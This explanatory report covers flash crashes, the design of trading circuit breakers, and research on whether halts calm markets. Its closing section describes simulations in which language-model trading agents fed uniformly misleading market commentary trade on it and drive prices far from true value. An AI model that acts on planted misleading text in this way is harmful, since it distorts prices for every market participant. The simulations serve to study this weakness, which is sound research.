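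Traders had therefore begun rushing to buy when fewer bonds were for sale. For six minutes, banks made few offers or none, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015). High-frequency firms kept trading, but they were often both buyer and seller in the same trade. A firm that sells to itself increases volume without supplying bonds to anyone else. As with the E-mini in 2010, trading volume was a misleading sign of liquidity. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reported both record trading volumes and deteriorating liquidity that day.

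The investigators' list convincingly describes the market's condition, but it doesn't explain the timing. Changing opinions about global risk affected trading all day, so they cannot explain why the price turned within a particular twelve minutes.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% of its value against the dollar and soon regained much of it. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, investigated with the Bank of England. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), attributes much of the fall to the time of day. London and New York were closed and Asian trading had barely begun, so few people were offering to buy pounds.

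The report also describes what it calls mechanistic amplifiers, meaning trades that a falling price triggered automatically. These included stop orders and the hedging of options, which are contracts that pay out if a price passes a certain level. In an invented example, a bank that has sold customers protection against a fall in the pound might hedge by selling £20 million when the pound is at $1.26. If the pound drops to $1.22, a payout becomes more likely and the bank needs to have sold £45 million in total. It must therefore sell another £25 million when there are fewest buyers.

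In *Market Functioning* (2017), Chris Salmon, then the Bank of England's head of markets, described the rest of the loop, in which both human and automated traders withdrew when the price moved unexpectedly. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* reports that a Bank of England staff paper found a very large number of mostly small trades, and abnormal price drops in the later stages. This fits an initial wave of selling followed by a fall that owed more to a lack of buyers.

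Individuals came under suspicion after the sterling flash crash too. The Financial Times had reported that regulators were looking at a trader at the American bank Citi in Japan. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* reports that the BIS found little or no data to suggest that anyone had caused the crash deliberately, although its report did not examine the conduct of individual banks or traders. Citi said that its trading operations had worked properly in a thin market.

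### Large order, thin market or similar reactions?

The table compares the three events. All of these are findings about financial trading.

| | US shares, 2010 | Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single large order | 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes | None identified as the cause | None identified; very many small trades |
| Liquidity at the start | Less than half of the early-morning level | Order book thinning | Very low, because of the hour |
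| Who withdrew | Most E-mini buyers, then many share-trading systems | Banks, for six minutes | Human and automated traders |
| Automatic reactions | Selling tied to volume, rapid reselling, stop orders | Rapid trading by high-frequency firms | Options hedging, stop orders |

The large order was probably necessary for the 2010 crash. Its sales matched the whole imbalance among longer-term investors, and no rival theory includes another source of selling that big. But thin liquidity did more to determine how far the price fell. The same company had sold as much over five hours without a crash, and on 6 May the market absorbed faster selling once buyers had returned. The high-frequency traders' similar habits made the crash worse mainly by inflating the volume that the selling algorithm was following.

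In the Treasury market, no single order stands out, so falling liquidity and many traders reacting in the same way must explain most of what happened. The official findings don't separate the two, partly because each strengthens the other. When one bank withdraws, the next trade moves the price further, and that larger move leads another bank to withdraw.

For sterling, the quiet hour matters most, because the same hedging orders would have met far more buyers in the London afternoon. But it cannot be the whole cause, since trading is quiet at that hour every night and the pound almost never falls 9%. Automatic selling made that night different. The sellers were independently following similar rules and didn't need shared software or a plan.

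All three investigations started from a crash and worked backwards, so they show which conditions were present but not how often the same conditions occur without trouble. The features that recur should therefore be interpreted with some caution.

One feature of these crashes was a market that had lost liquidity before the decisive orders arrived. Another was orders that ignored price, as the 2010 algorithm's did, or that grew as the price got worse, as those from stop orders and options hedging did. None of these orders were restrained by price limits, which can slow a price spiral in shops when buyers set them.

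Liquidity suppliers were also free to leave, because the E-mini market did not require them to keep offering prices. Each firm that withdrew was limiting its own losses, but together they removed the buyers everyone had counted on when setting their risk limits.

Traders also reacted to signals from other traders' activity, such as volume, recent prices or a bank's disappearance from the order book. Outside news can start the same process. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and shares briefly crashed because so many traders acted on the message at once. Yueshen also counts this episode among the flash crashes.

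Finally, the orders arrived too fast for new buyers or sellers to step in. Long-term investors who might have bought Accenture at $20 had no time to notice the price. The first sharp drop in sterling lasted about eight seconds, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, and Salmon remarked that the whole event took less time than buying a morning latte.

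## How does a trading circuit breaker work?

A circuit breaker gives potential buyers time to step in, which they did not have when sterling crashed in 2016. Its designers must decide what it measures, what threshold triggers it, what it stops, and how trading resumes.

Regulators and exchanges give three main reasons for these rules. According to a 2011 rule filing in the US Federal Register, market-wide halts give traders a chance to learn of large price movements and respond to them, and give buyers and sellers time to come back into balance. The third reason is protection from errors, such as an order with a misplaced decimal point. The filing compares the halts to a speed bump and says they were not intended to stop markets from adjusting to new price levels.

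### From the 1987 crash to the current rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, reported on the crash the following January. According to the summary in WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation*, the task force concluded that the markets for shares, options and futures were really one market. It also concluded that trading halts, overloaded systems and unanswered telephones had fuelled the fall by making that market hard to reach.

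The 1987 halts that the report partly blamed were improvised, and traders who fear that a market might close at any moment have a good reason to sell immediately. The report led the exchanges to adopt more halts in 1988, this time with published thresholds that applied to all these markets at once. Staff of a government Working Group on financial markets wrote that the aim was to replace "ad hoc and destabilizing halts" with orderly, planned ones.

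The first thresholds were a fixed number of Dow points, so they became tighter as share prices rose. The lowest was a fall of 250 points, which was 14% of the Dow's level just after the 1987 crash but only 4.1% by November 1996, when the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that no halt had yet occurred. The exchanges raised the thresholds, and the first halts came on 27 October 1997. The exchanges later switched to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) converted into points every quarter.

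These thresholds did not halt trading in the 2010 flash crash. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest, just short of the first threshold of 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the worst of the crash came at about 2:45 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker* explains that the first threshold had no effect after 2:30. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a more sensitive market-wide breaker and a system of price bands for individual securities.

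### Stopping the whole market

The market-wide breaker measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* lists the thresholds in force in 2026, which have not changed since the 2012 approval. The index values below assume a previous close of 7,000.

| Level | Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
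|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. If the index falls 7% below the previous close, recovers after the halt and then falls to that level again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. Rises in the index don't trigger a halt.

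During a halt, traders can still cancel their orders, and the exchange where a share is listed accepts new ones. Nasdaq publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders for the full 15 minutes, so potential buyers can see how much is for sale. Each share then reopens in its own auction. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), designated market makers can run these auctions by hand if necessary, so some shares may take longer than 15 minutes to reopen.

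The NYSE holds no reopening auctions after 3:50 p.m., and any share still halted at that point waits for the closing auction. This helps explain the late-afternoon exception, because a 15-minute halt that began at 3:40 would end at 3:55, too late for normal trading to resume. The current thresholds first triggered a halt on 9 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

One company's shares can collapse while the overall market is calm, so American exchanges also apply a price band to each stock and exchange-traded fund. This rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers both rises and falls in price. It began in April 2013 and became permanent in 2019.

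The band surrounds a reference price, which is the average price of the security's trades over the previous five minutes. Under the full rule text in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the reference price changes only when this average has moved by at least 1%. Each new reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.

For securities that closed above $3 the day before, the band extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds (Tier 1) and 10% for most others (Tier 2). Cheaper securities have wider bands. The Tier 1 bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

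Nobody can trade outside the band. If Accenture's shares were at $30, nobody could trade them below $28.50 until the band moved, so their price could not collapse as fast now as it did in 2010.

Because the band follows recent trades, it stops fast falls but not slow ones. If a Tier 1 share trades steadily while its price drops by 1% a minute, the five-minute average stays about 2.5% above the current price, and the delay in updating the reference price adds at most 1% to that gap. The share never reaches its lower band, yet it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour. The market-wide breaker instead measures the total fall since the previous day, however long the fall takes.

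If the lowest offer to sell drops to the lower band and nobody is bidding that much, the security enters a limit state. The same happens if the highest bid reaches the upper band. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders waiting at that price. If any remain, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes; otherwise, trading continues with new bands.

The 15 seconds help to separate a brief shortage of orders from a lasting change in what people will pay. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), the pauses are for "more fundamental price moves" rather than errors and momentary gaps in liquidity. Most limit states are brief. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states that year, of which about 11% led to a pause. The roughly 1,000 Tier 1 company shares together had only about one pause every two or three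 days.

### A $50 stock, from the fall to the reopening

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $50, so its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. Just before 11:00, a fund starts selling quickly and fills every buy order at $47.50 or higher. At 11:00:00 the lowest sell offer is at $47.50, and the stock enters a limit state.

If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, trading continues and the exchanges' data systems recalculate the average. If the average is now $49.20, the new band runs from $46.74 to $51.66.

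Suppose instead that some of those shares are still unsold at 11:00:15. The listing exchange pauses the stock until 11:05:15 and collects orders for an auction, in which everyone trades at the same price. The exchange looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands. By the end of the pause, it has these orders:

| Auction price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
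|---|---|---|---|
| $47 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| $46 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $45 | 90,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The stock reopens at $46, where 50,000 shares trade. That price becomes the new reference, so the band now runs from $43.70 to $48.30. The stock has lost 8% and can fall further.

The auction has price limits too, called collars. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017) sets out the method the listing exchanges agreed on. After heavy selling, the lowest permitted auction price in this example is $45.12, which is 5% below the lower band, and the highest is $52.50, the old upper band.

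Now suppose the buyers of 30,000 shares at $46 have not arrived by 11:05:15. The highest price at which the most shares could trade is $45, which is below the collar. The exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the bottom collar to about $42.75. The stock reopens at $46 if those buyers arrive during the extension and at $45 if they do not. The exchange can repeat these extensions, each time widening the collar only on the side where the price falls outside it.

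A halt for company news needs wider price collars, because news can justify a large price change in either direction. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2025), Nasdaq initially sets these collars 10% above and below the last price, or at $45 and $55 for a stock halted at $50.

### Bands without pauses at night

Limit Up-Limit Down has so far covered only the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026) reports that five exchange operators plan to introduce trading 23 hours a day, five days a week. The new hours are due to begin on 6 December 2026, along with overnight price bands that the SEC approved in August.

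Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., each stock will have to trade within a fixed price band. The band will be based on the closing price and the last price as of 7:45 p.m. Its lower limit will be 20% below the lower of the two, and its upper limit will be 20% above the higher. For example, a stock that closed at $50 and slipped to $48 by 7:45 p.m. could trade between $38.40 and $60.

Reaching the edge of this band will not trigger an automatic pause, because the exchanges expect too few overnight traders for a reopening auction to work well. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) explains that the listing exchange can halt a share if the band is preventing trades at a realistic price, but the share then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. The exchanges plan to gather data and, in 2027, propose bands that move with the market.

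### Shorter pauses, auctions and checks inside firms

The table compares the two American daytime rules with three other kinds of control.

| Control | What it measures | Threshold | What stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7%, 13% or 20% | All US shares and related options and futures | Auctions after at least 15 minutes, or the next day |
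| Limit Up-Limit Down | Distance from the five-minute average price | Usually 5% or 10%, for 15 seconds | One security | Auction after at least five minutes |
| Short futures pause | Price change over a very short time, or the change that stop orders would cause | Set for each contract | One contract, sometimes with related ones | Auction, often within seconds |
| European volatility auction | Distance of the next trade from recent prices | Set by each venue | Continuous trading in one security | At the auction price, usually within minutes |
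| Checks inside a firm | The firm's own orders, positions and messages | Set by the firm, within legal requirements | One order, one program or all the firm's orders | Staff correct the problem and switch trading back on |

During the 2010 flash crash, the threat of stop orders triggered a five-second pause in E-mini futures trading. That is too short for people to think, but long enough for trading software to send new buy orders. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has since added a check on how far the price moves within a short time, whatever the cause.

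The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large, sudden price movement. It lets the venues set the thresholds. Many respond to such a movement by switching from continuous trading to an auction. Xetra, the main German share-trading system, checks each potential trade against two price ranges, one around the last traded price and the other around the last auction price. If the trade would fall outside either range, Xetra collects orders for a few minutes and ends the auction at a random moment, which makes it harder to place a misleading order at the last second.

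Checks inside firms can stop a mistaken order before it affects the market price. Besides the credit and capital limits discussed with Knight Capital, the American market access rule requires brokers to block orders whose price or size looks wrong. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have similar checks and to limit how many messages they send. These firms must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

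One of the EU requirements is that a firm's system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated trades and stay off until an authorised member of staff turns it back on. This addresses almost exactly what went wrong at Knight, where even a high limit would have stopped the router early.

But a firm's checks cover only its own orders, so they cannot detect when a hundred firms, each within its limits, together sell more than the market can absorb.

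## Do circuit breakers calm markets or make panics worse?

A market-wide halt can stop a hundred firms at once, but traders know the thresholds in advance and may trade differently before a halt because they fear being shut out. Economists have argued since the 1987 crash about which effect is stronger. Their evidence comes from securities trading rather than shopping.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Some study price discovery, which is how a market arrives at a price that lasts. Others study volatility, or how much the price jumps around, which matters most just after trading resumes. Others study trading costs, usually measured by the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. A halt can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, an auction might find a sensible price for a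 share but leave market makers so nervous that they keep their spreads wide for the next hour.

### Buyers who don't know what price they will get

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) makes a theoretical case for halts, based on the limited information traders have when they place orders. Suppose someone thinks a share is worth $50 and sees that it last traded at $45. A market order buys at whatever price is available when it arrives, which in a fast market could be $43 or $55. A limit order at $48 rules out paying $55, but it can't respond to what other traders are doing at that moment. It is most likely to go through when many sellers have arrived, perhaps because they know the share is worth less than $48.

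Some buyers will stay away when they can't predict the price they will pay, which makes the price even less predictable for the rest. In Greenwald and Stein's models, a large enough surge of orders pushes prices far from the level that fully informed traders would agree on. A halt that ends in an auction can help because buyers see the likely price and the imbalance of orders before they commit.

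Greenwald and Stein said only that a well-designed breaker may help. Their argument also assumes there are buyers who would trade if they knew the price. If the news is so bad that nobody wants the share at $45, a halt only postpones the fall.

### The magnet effect

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that trading halts could make price swings larger, since traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward. Economists call this the magnet effect because a nearby halt threshold pulls the price towards it.

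Suppose an index closed at 100 yesterday and is now at 94, and the market will close for the day if it reaches 93. Investors want to sell 400 more blocks of shares today, at 100 an hour. Every 100 blocks sold push the index down half a point, and new buyers bring it back to 94 within the hour. If everyone keeps to this plan, the index never drops below 93.5.

Now suppose some investors who had planned to sell later worry about getting stuck. The index reaches 93 if 200 blocks are sold in the first hour, so the market closes if a third of the later sellers move their sales forward. Anyone who expects a closure has a reason to sell immediately too, which makes a closure more likely. If the threshold were 90 instead, selling all 400 blocks at once would take the index only to 92, and nobody would need to sell early.

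A price close to a threshold may well reach it without any magnet effect. If an index at 94 is equally likely to rise or fall by a point, it has a 50% chance of reaching 93 before 95, whether or not there is a halt at 93. The magnet effect is how much the halt raises that probability.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derived a magnet effect from a model of investors who trade to share risk. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains the effect in a market with no other flaws. An optimist borrows to buy shares, and the share price averages the valuations of the optimist and a pessimist, weighted by their wealth. Once the market closes, the optimist can't sell shares to avoid defaulting, and so can't risk holding shares bought with borrowed money. The price has to drop to what the pessimist will pay.

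Suppose the optimist values a share at $100 and the pessimist at $90. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price is about $99, and a closure would lower it by about $9, to $90. If they are equally wealthy, the price is about $95, and a closure would lower it by only about $5. A circuit breaker therefore adds more volatility when pessimists have little of the wealth, a result that surprised the researchers.

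The optimist expects the closure and starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, which brings the closure nearer. When the price is far from the threshold, the breaker hardly changes the probability of reaching it. The effect grows as the price approaches the threshold, then disappears once the price gets there. Regulators who choose a threshold using data from years without a breaker will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will stop trading.

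In the draft version of the model, a breaker increases volatility but makes very wide daily price ranges less common. In the 2024 version, investors can be better or worse off overall, so the model doesn't show that halts do more harm than good. A halt in the model also lasts for the rest of the day, and investors with borrowed money have much less to fear from a 15-minute pause.

The type of threshold may matter too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that the magnet effect is weaker when volatility, rather than price, triggers the halt.

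### China's four-day experiment

China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a year of extreme price movements. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. Chen and colleagues report that its loss grew from 5% to 7% within seven minutes after the first halt. On 7 January it passed both thresholds again, and the session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after four trading days.

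The sequence looks very much like a magnet effect. When trading resumed, prices could fall only two more percentage points before trading would stop until the next day. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), offers this effect as a potential explanation, since investors may have rushed to sell for fear of being locked in. But the market was already under stress, and prices might have fallen 7% on those days anyway.

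The first American halts, on 27 October 1997, followed a similar course. Trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%. It resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which triggered a second halt and closed the market for the day. Here too, the second threshold was close to the first and triggered a much longer halt. Many in the industry later suspected that this design had added to the selling.

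### Four halts in March 2020

The current American thresholds are much further apart, and the four halts of March 2020 were their first real test. The table shows the falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close, taken from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
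| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Each halt began when the index had fallen 7%. The index fell further at some point after each one but never reached the second threshold of 13%.

The working group consisted of exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the exchanges were assessing their own rules. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January. Rising prices triggered most of the single-stock pauses after the reopenings, as the market at first bounced back.

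The evidence on volatility is less convincing. The group measured how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved each second, and found that these movements quickly shrank after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and share prices are usually most volatile in the morning, so some of this decline would have happened anyway.

The report is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. According to its main analysis, volatility settled near the average for the turbulent weeks between late February and the start of May, and only exchange-traded products came close to January's levels. But according to its conclusion, volatility in general returned to January's levels. It is therefore unclear whether the market returned to normal after the halts or only to ordinary crisis conditions.

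The MWCB Working Group also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, arguing that the index had continued to fall after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. But a magnet effect would occur before a halt, so later prices are weak evidence about it. The events of 11 March are more relevant, because the index fell by as much as 6.07% that day and then rose.

We also can't learn much about a magnet effect from the three early halts. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, so hardly anyone had time to rush to sell before the halt. The halt on 18 March would be a better test, since the index had been falling for about two hours.

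*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the same four halts by other researchers, finds that volatility and spreads increased immediately after trading resumed. It also finds that trading volume rose and that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, and it concludes that the halts helped on balance. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, also judged circuit breakers favourably in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Investment Executive, the federation's researchers found that returns stabilised and prices became more informative, but that spreads widened.

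Both studies report higher trading costs, despite their encouraging titles or conclusions. Neither can show what the market would have done without the halts, because a market-wide halt leaves no American shares trading normally for comparison.

### What would have happened without a pause?

Pauses in single shares are easier to study because there are thousands of them. But exchanges pause only shares whose prices are already moving sharply, and those shares would probably have stayed volatile anyway. Researchers need to compare them with shares that had similar shocks but no pause.

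In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) studied 195 pauses in Nasdaq shares between June 2010 and June 2014, chosen because there was enough trading before and after to measure. They compared these with 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010, before American pauses existed, when the same shares moved by more than 5% in five minutes.

After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as in the comparison group for around half an hour. Spreads were about 20% wider for the next hour. Volatility was also higher in the half hour before a pause, which Hautsch and Horvath attribute to the magnet effect.

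But price discovery improved. Traders used the pause to place orders against the price movement, buying after a fall and selling after a rise. They cancelled around 70% of the orders they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80% on normal days, which suggests these orders were relatively serious. The version published two years later, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), also concludes that pauses help price discovery but add volatility afterwards.

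The comparison may exaggerate the harm. Until April 2013, a share paused only after moving 10% from its highest or lowest price in the previous five minutes, while a move of just over 5% was enough to enter the comparison group. The pauses were spread fairly evenly over the four years, so most came under the older rule. If the paused shares had suffered larger shocks, they would have been more volatile before and after, even without a pause.

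Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used differences in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's thresholds to estimate the effect of a pause without comparing different years. The exchange sets its thresholds in yen, according to the share's price bracket, so they vary from about 1.5% to 3% of the price. If two shares each fall 2% on overnight news, and one has a threshold of 1.6% and the other 2.5%, only the first pauses, for a reason unrelated to the news.

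Their data covered Japan's 500 most valuable listed companies from January 2014 to March 2021. Most pauses occurred at the 9 a.m. opening, when about 9% of the shares paused on an average day, typically for three minutes. When Toyota was due to open on 13 March 2020, the orders implied a price of 5,850 yen, down from 6,309 the day before. New buy orders arrived during the pause, and trading began nine minutes later at 5,926 yen.

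Kasahara and Yamada isolated the effect of the pause and found that it reduced volatility over the first half hour of trading by about 31% and narrowed spreads by about 0.08 percentage points. In a simple comparison, paused shares had looked more volatile than other shares. Prices at 9 a.m. were less accurate for paused shares, but the difference had disappeared by the time trading began.

A paused share starts trading a few minutes later than others, when the market may already be calmer. This difference in timing can't explain the whole result, because paused shares were still about 10% less volatile in the half hour that began 90 minutes after they opened.

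The Tokyo pauses worked less well for volatile shares and for shares that had been falling, especially when the whole market was down. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that traders are more reluctant to buy in those conditions. If so, pauses are least effective in the conditions regulators worry about most.

The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies also measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had pauses with one that didn't, so their estimate includes any harm done by traders who expected a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compared shares within a market where every trader knew the rule, so their method can't detect whether the rule makes all shares somewhat more volatile. They found no magnet effect, but nobody can trade before the opening auction, so sellers have no chance to get out before a pause begins.

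They also suggest that the Nasdaq pauses mostly involved small, thinly traded companies. This seems unlikely to explain much, since Hautsch and Horvath excluded pauses with little trading around them and reported that their sample tilted slightly towards large companies.

In the ESMA study, Guillaumie and colleagues examined halts on European trading venues between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments. They found lower volatility and wider spreads after halts, and no damage to price discovery. Lower volatility alone does not show that a halt worked, because breakers stop trading when volatility is near its peak.

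| Study | Price discovery | Later volatility | Trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath: Nasdaq shares, 2010–14 | Better during the pause | About double for half an hour | Spreads about 20% wider |
| Kasahara and Yamada: Tokyo shares, 2014–21 | No difference once trading starts | About 31% lower for half an hour | Narrower spreads |
| Guillaumie and colleagues: European venues, 2016 | No harm | Lower | Wider spreads |
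| World Federation of Exchanges: US market, March 2020 | More informative prices | More stable returns | Wider spreads |

The studies agree most about price discovery, which no study in the table found to be worse once trading resumed. Three of the four found wider spreads. They disagree most about later volatility, on which the two studies with the clearest comparison groups reached opposite conclusions.

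### How wide, how long and why

Traders have a strong reason to rush only if a halt is likely and would cost them a lot, so a narrow threshold is not necessarily more dangerous than a wide one. China's second threshold met both conditions, because it was two percentage points past the first and would lock investors in until the next day. Tokyo's thresholds are tighter than China's were, but its pauses usually end within minutes.

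America's 7% threshold is normally so far away that traders can ignore it. Between 1962 and the working group's report, the S&P 500 fell that far below the previous close on only 16 days, including the four in March 2020. In 2016, after the Chinese halts, a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended widening the threshold to 10% because of the magnet effect. The working group saw no need to widen it after March 2020.

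Longer halts give slow buyers more time to arrive, but they can also do harm. In *Single stock circuit breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, James Brugler and Oliver Linton compared reopening auctions whose lengths differed for reasons unrelated to the condition of the shares. During July and August 2011, longer auctions worsened trading conditions in the suspended share, as measured by its volume, frequency of trading and volatility.

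Hautsch and Horvath likewise found that most of the adjustment in orders happened early in the five-minute pause. They suggest that the existence of a pause matters more than its length. The Tokyo exchange takes advantage of this by letting trading start as soon as new orders bring the price back within the permitted range. Otherwise, it widens the range every three minutes.

The effect of a halt also depends on why prices moved. Hautsch and Horvath cite research on New York Stock Exchange halts between 1974 and 1988, which found that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts for news but to reverse after halts for an imbalance of orders. This fits Greenwald and Stein's theory, in which a halt helps when willing buyers are missing, though a halt can't make a company worth more than the news implies.

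Evidence from a small stock market in the 1987 crash supports the same conclusion. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) reports that halts reduced the initial loss and the next morning's order imbalance but had no effect on where prices eventually settled.

### When only part of the market stops

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American share prices opened sharply lower and exchanges imposed 1,278 trading pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. The SEC's chair told an advisory committee that some of these funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, in a speech quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

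Arbitrage normally prevents such gaps. If a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share and the fund trades at $40, a trader can buy the fund, sell the shares it holds and keep the difference. But nearly half of the funds' underlying shares had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning. Traders could not sell those shares or be sure what they were worth. Once trading in a fund was paused, nobody could buy it to close the gap.

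Late openings can't be the full explanation. QQQ, a fund that tracks Nasdaq's largest companies, also swung wildly, although all the Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. The pauses were concentrated in 327 exchange-traded products, which averaged more than three each, while 80% of such products had none. For many of the 327, a five-minute pause and an auction evidently had not produced a price that held.

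The reopening method may have been partly to blame. By March 2020, two exchanges used price collars with extensions when funds reopened, but Nasdaq did not yet. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without these extensions were more likely to pause again within half an hour of a market-wide halt. The funds were listed on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways, but the result supports waiting for enough orders rather than reopening at a fixed time.

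Mismatched rules caused a different problem in the futures market. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, S&P 500 futures had already fallen overnight to their 5% limit. Because they could fall no further, their price did not show how much lower traders expected shares to open. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has since widened that limit to 7%. After a market-wide halt, it now also reopens futures five minutes before shares, which gives share traders a price to go by.

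Halting trading in one share can also affect others that are still trading. If an oil company's shares pause after a sharp fall, traders may sell its competitors instead, or stop trading them until they know more. In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) studied this on the London Stock Exchange. They compared how other shares reacted when one share halted and when one moved almost far enough to halt. This helps to separate the effect of the halt from that of the bad news, which could unsettle competitors either way.

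A share can be halted on one exchange and still trade on another. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders move from the main market to a smaller one when both may be halted. Guillaumie and colleagues studied European cases in which the main exchange halted a share but smaller venues kept trading it. Activity on the smaller venues fell drastically and liquidity dried up, because investors were waiting for the main exchange's auction to set a price.

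## What happens when language-model agents trade in simulated markets?

Researchers have begun to use simulated markets to test how trading halts would work on AI traders. A simulation can run the same hour with and without a halt, which nobody can do with the real market of March 2020. All the results in this section come from simulations and laboratory games about securities, not from real trading or from shopping.

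### Better prices with good information, worse with bad

Ross and colleagues had language models trade a single stock alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The stock's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. The models saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net order.

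The researchers raised the share of AI traders from zero to 100%, using one model at a time. Prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced noise traders. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value.

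In a second experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, prices stayed accurate. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error then grew as AI traders made up more of the market. When all the traders were AI, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders.

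The agents agreed with one another in both versions. When the true value jumps to $120 and the price is still $100, agents that trust the estimate buy because they think the share is underpriced by $20. Agents that believe the commentary sell because they think it is worth about $92 to $96. Agreement moves the price quickly towards whatever the agents believe, which helps if they are right and does harm if they are wrong. Noise traders have no view of the share's value, and their orders mostly cancel out.

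Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

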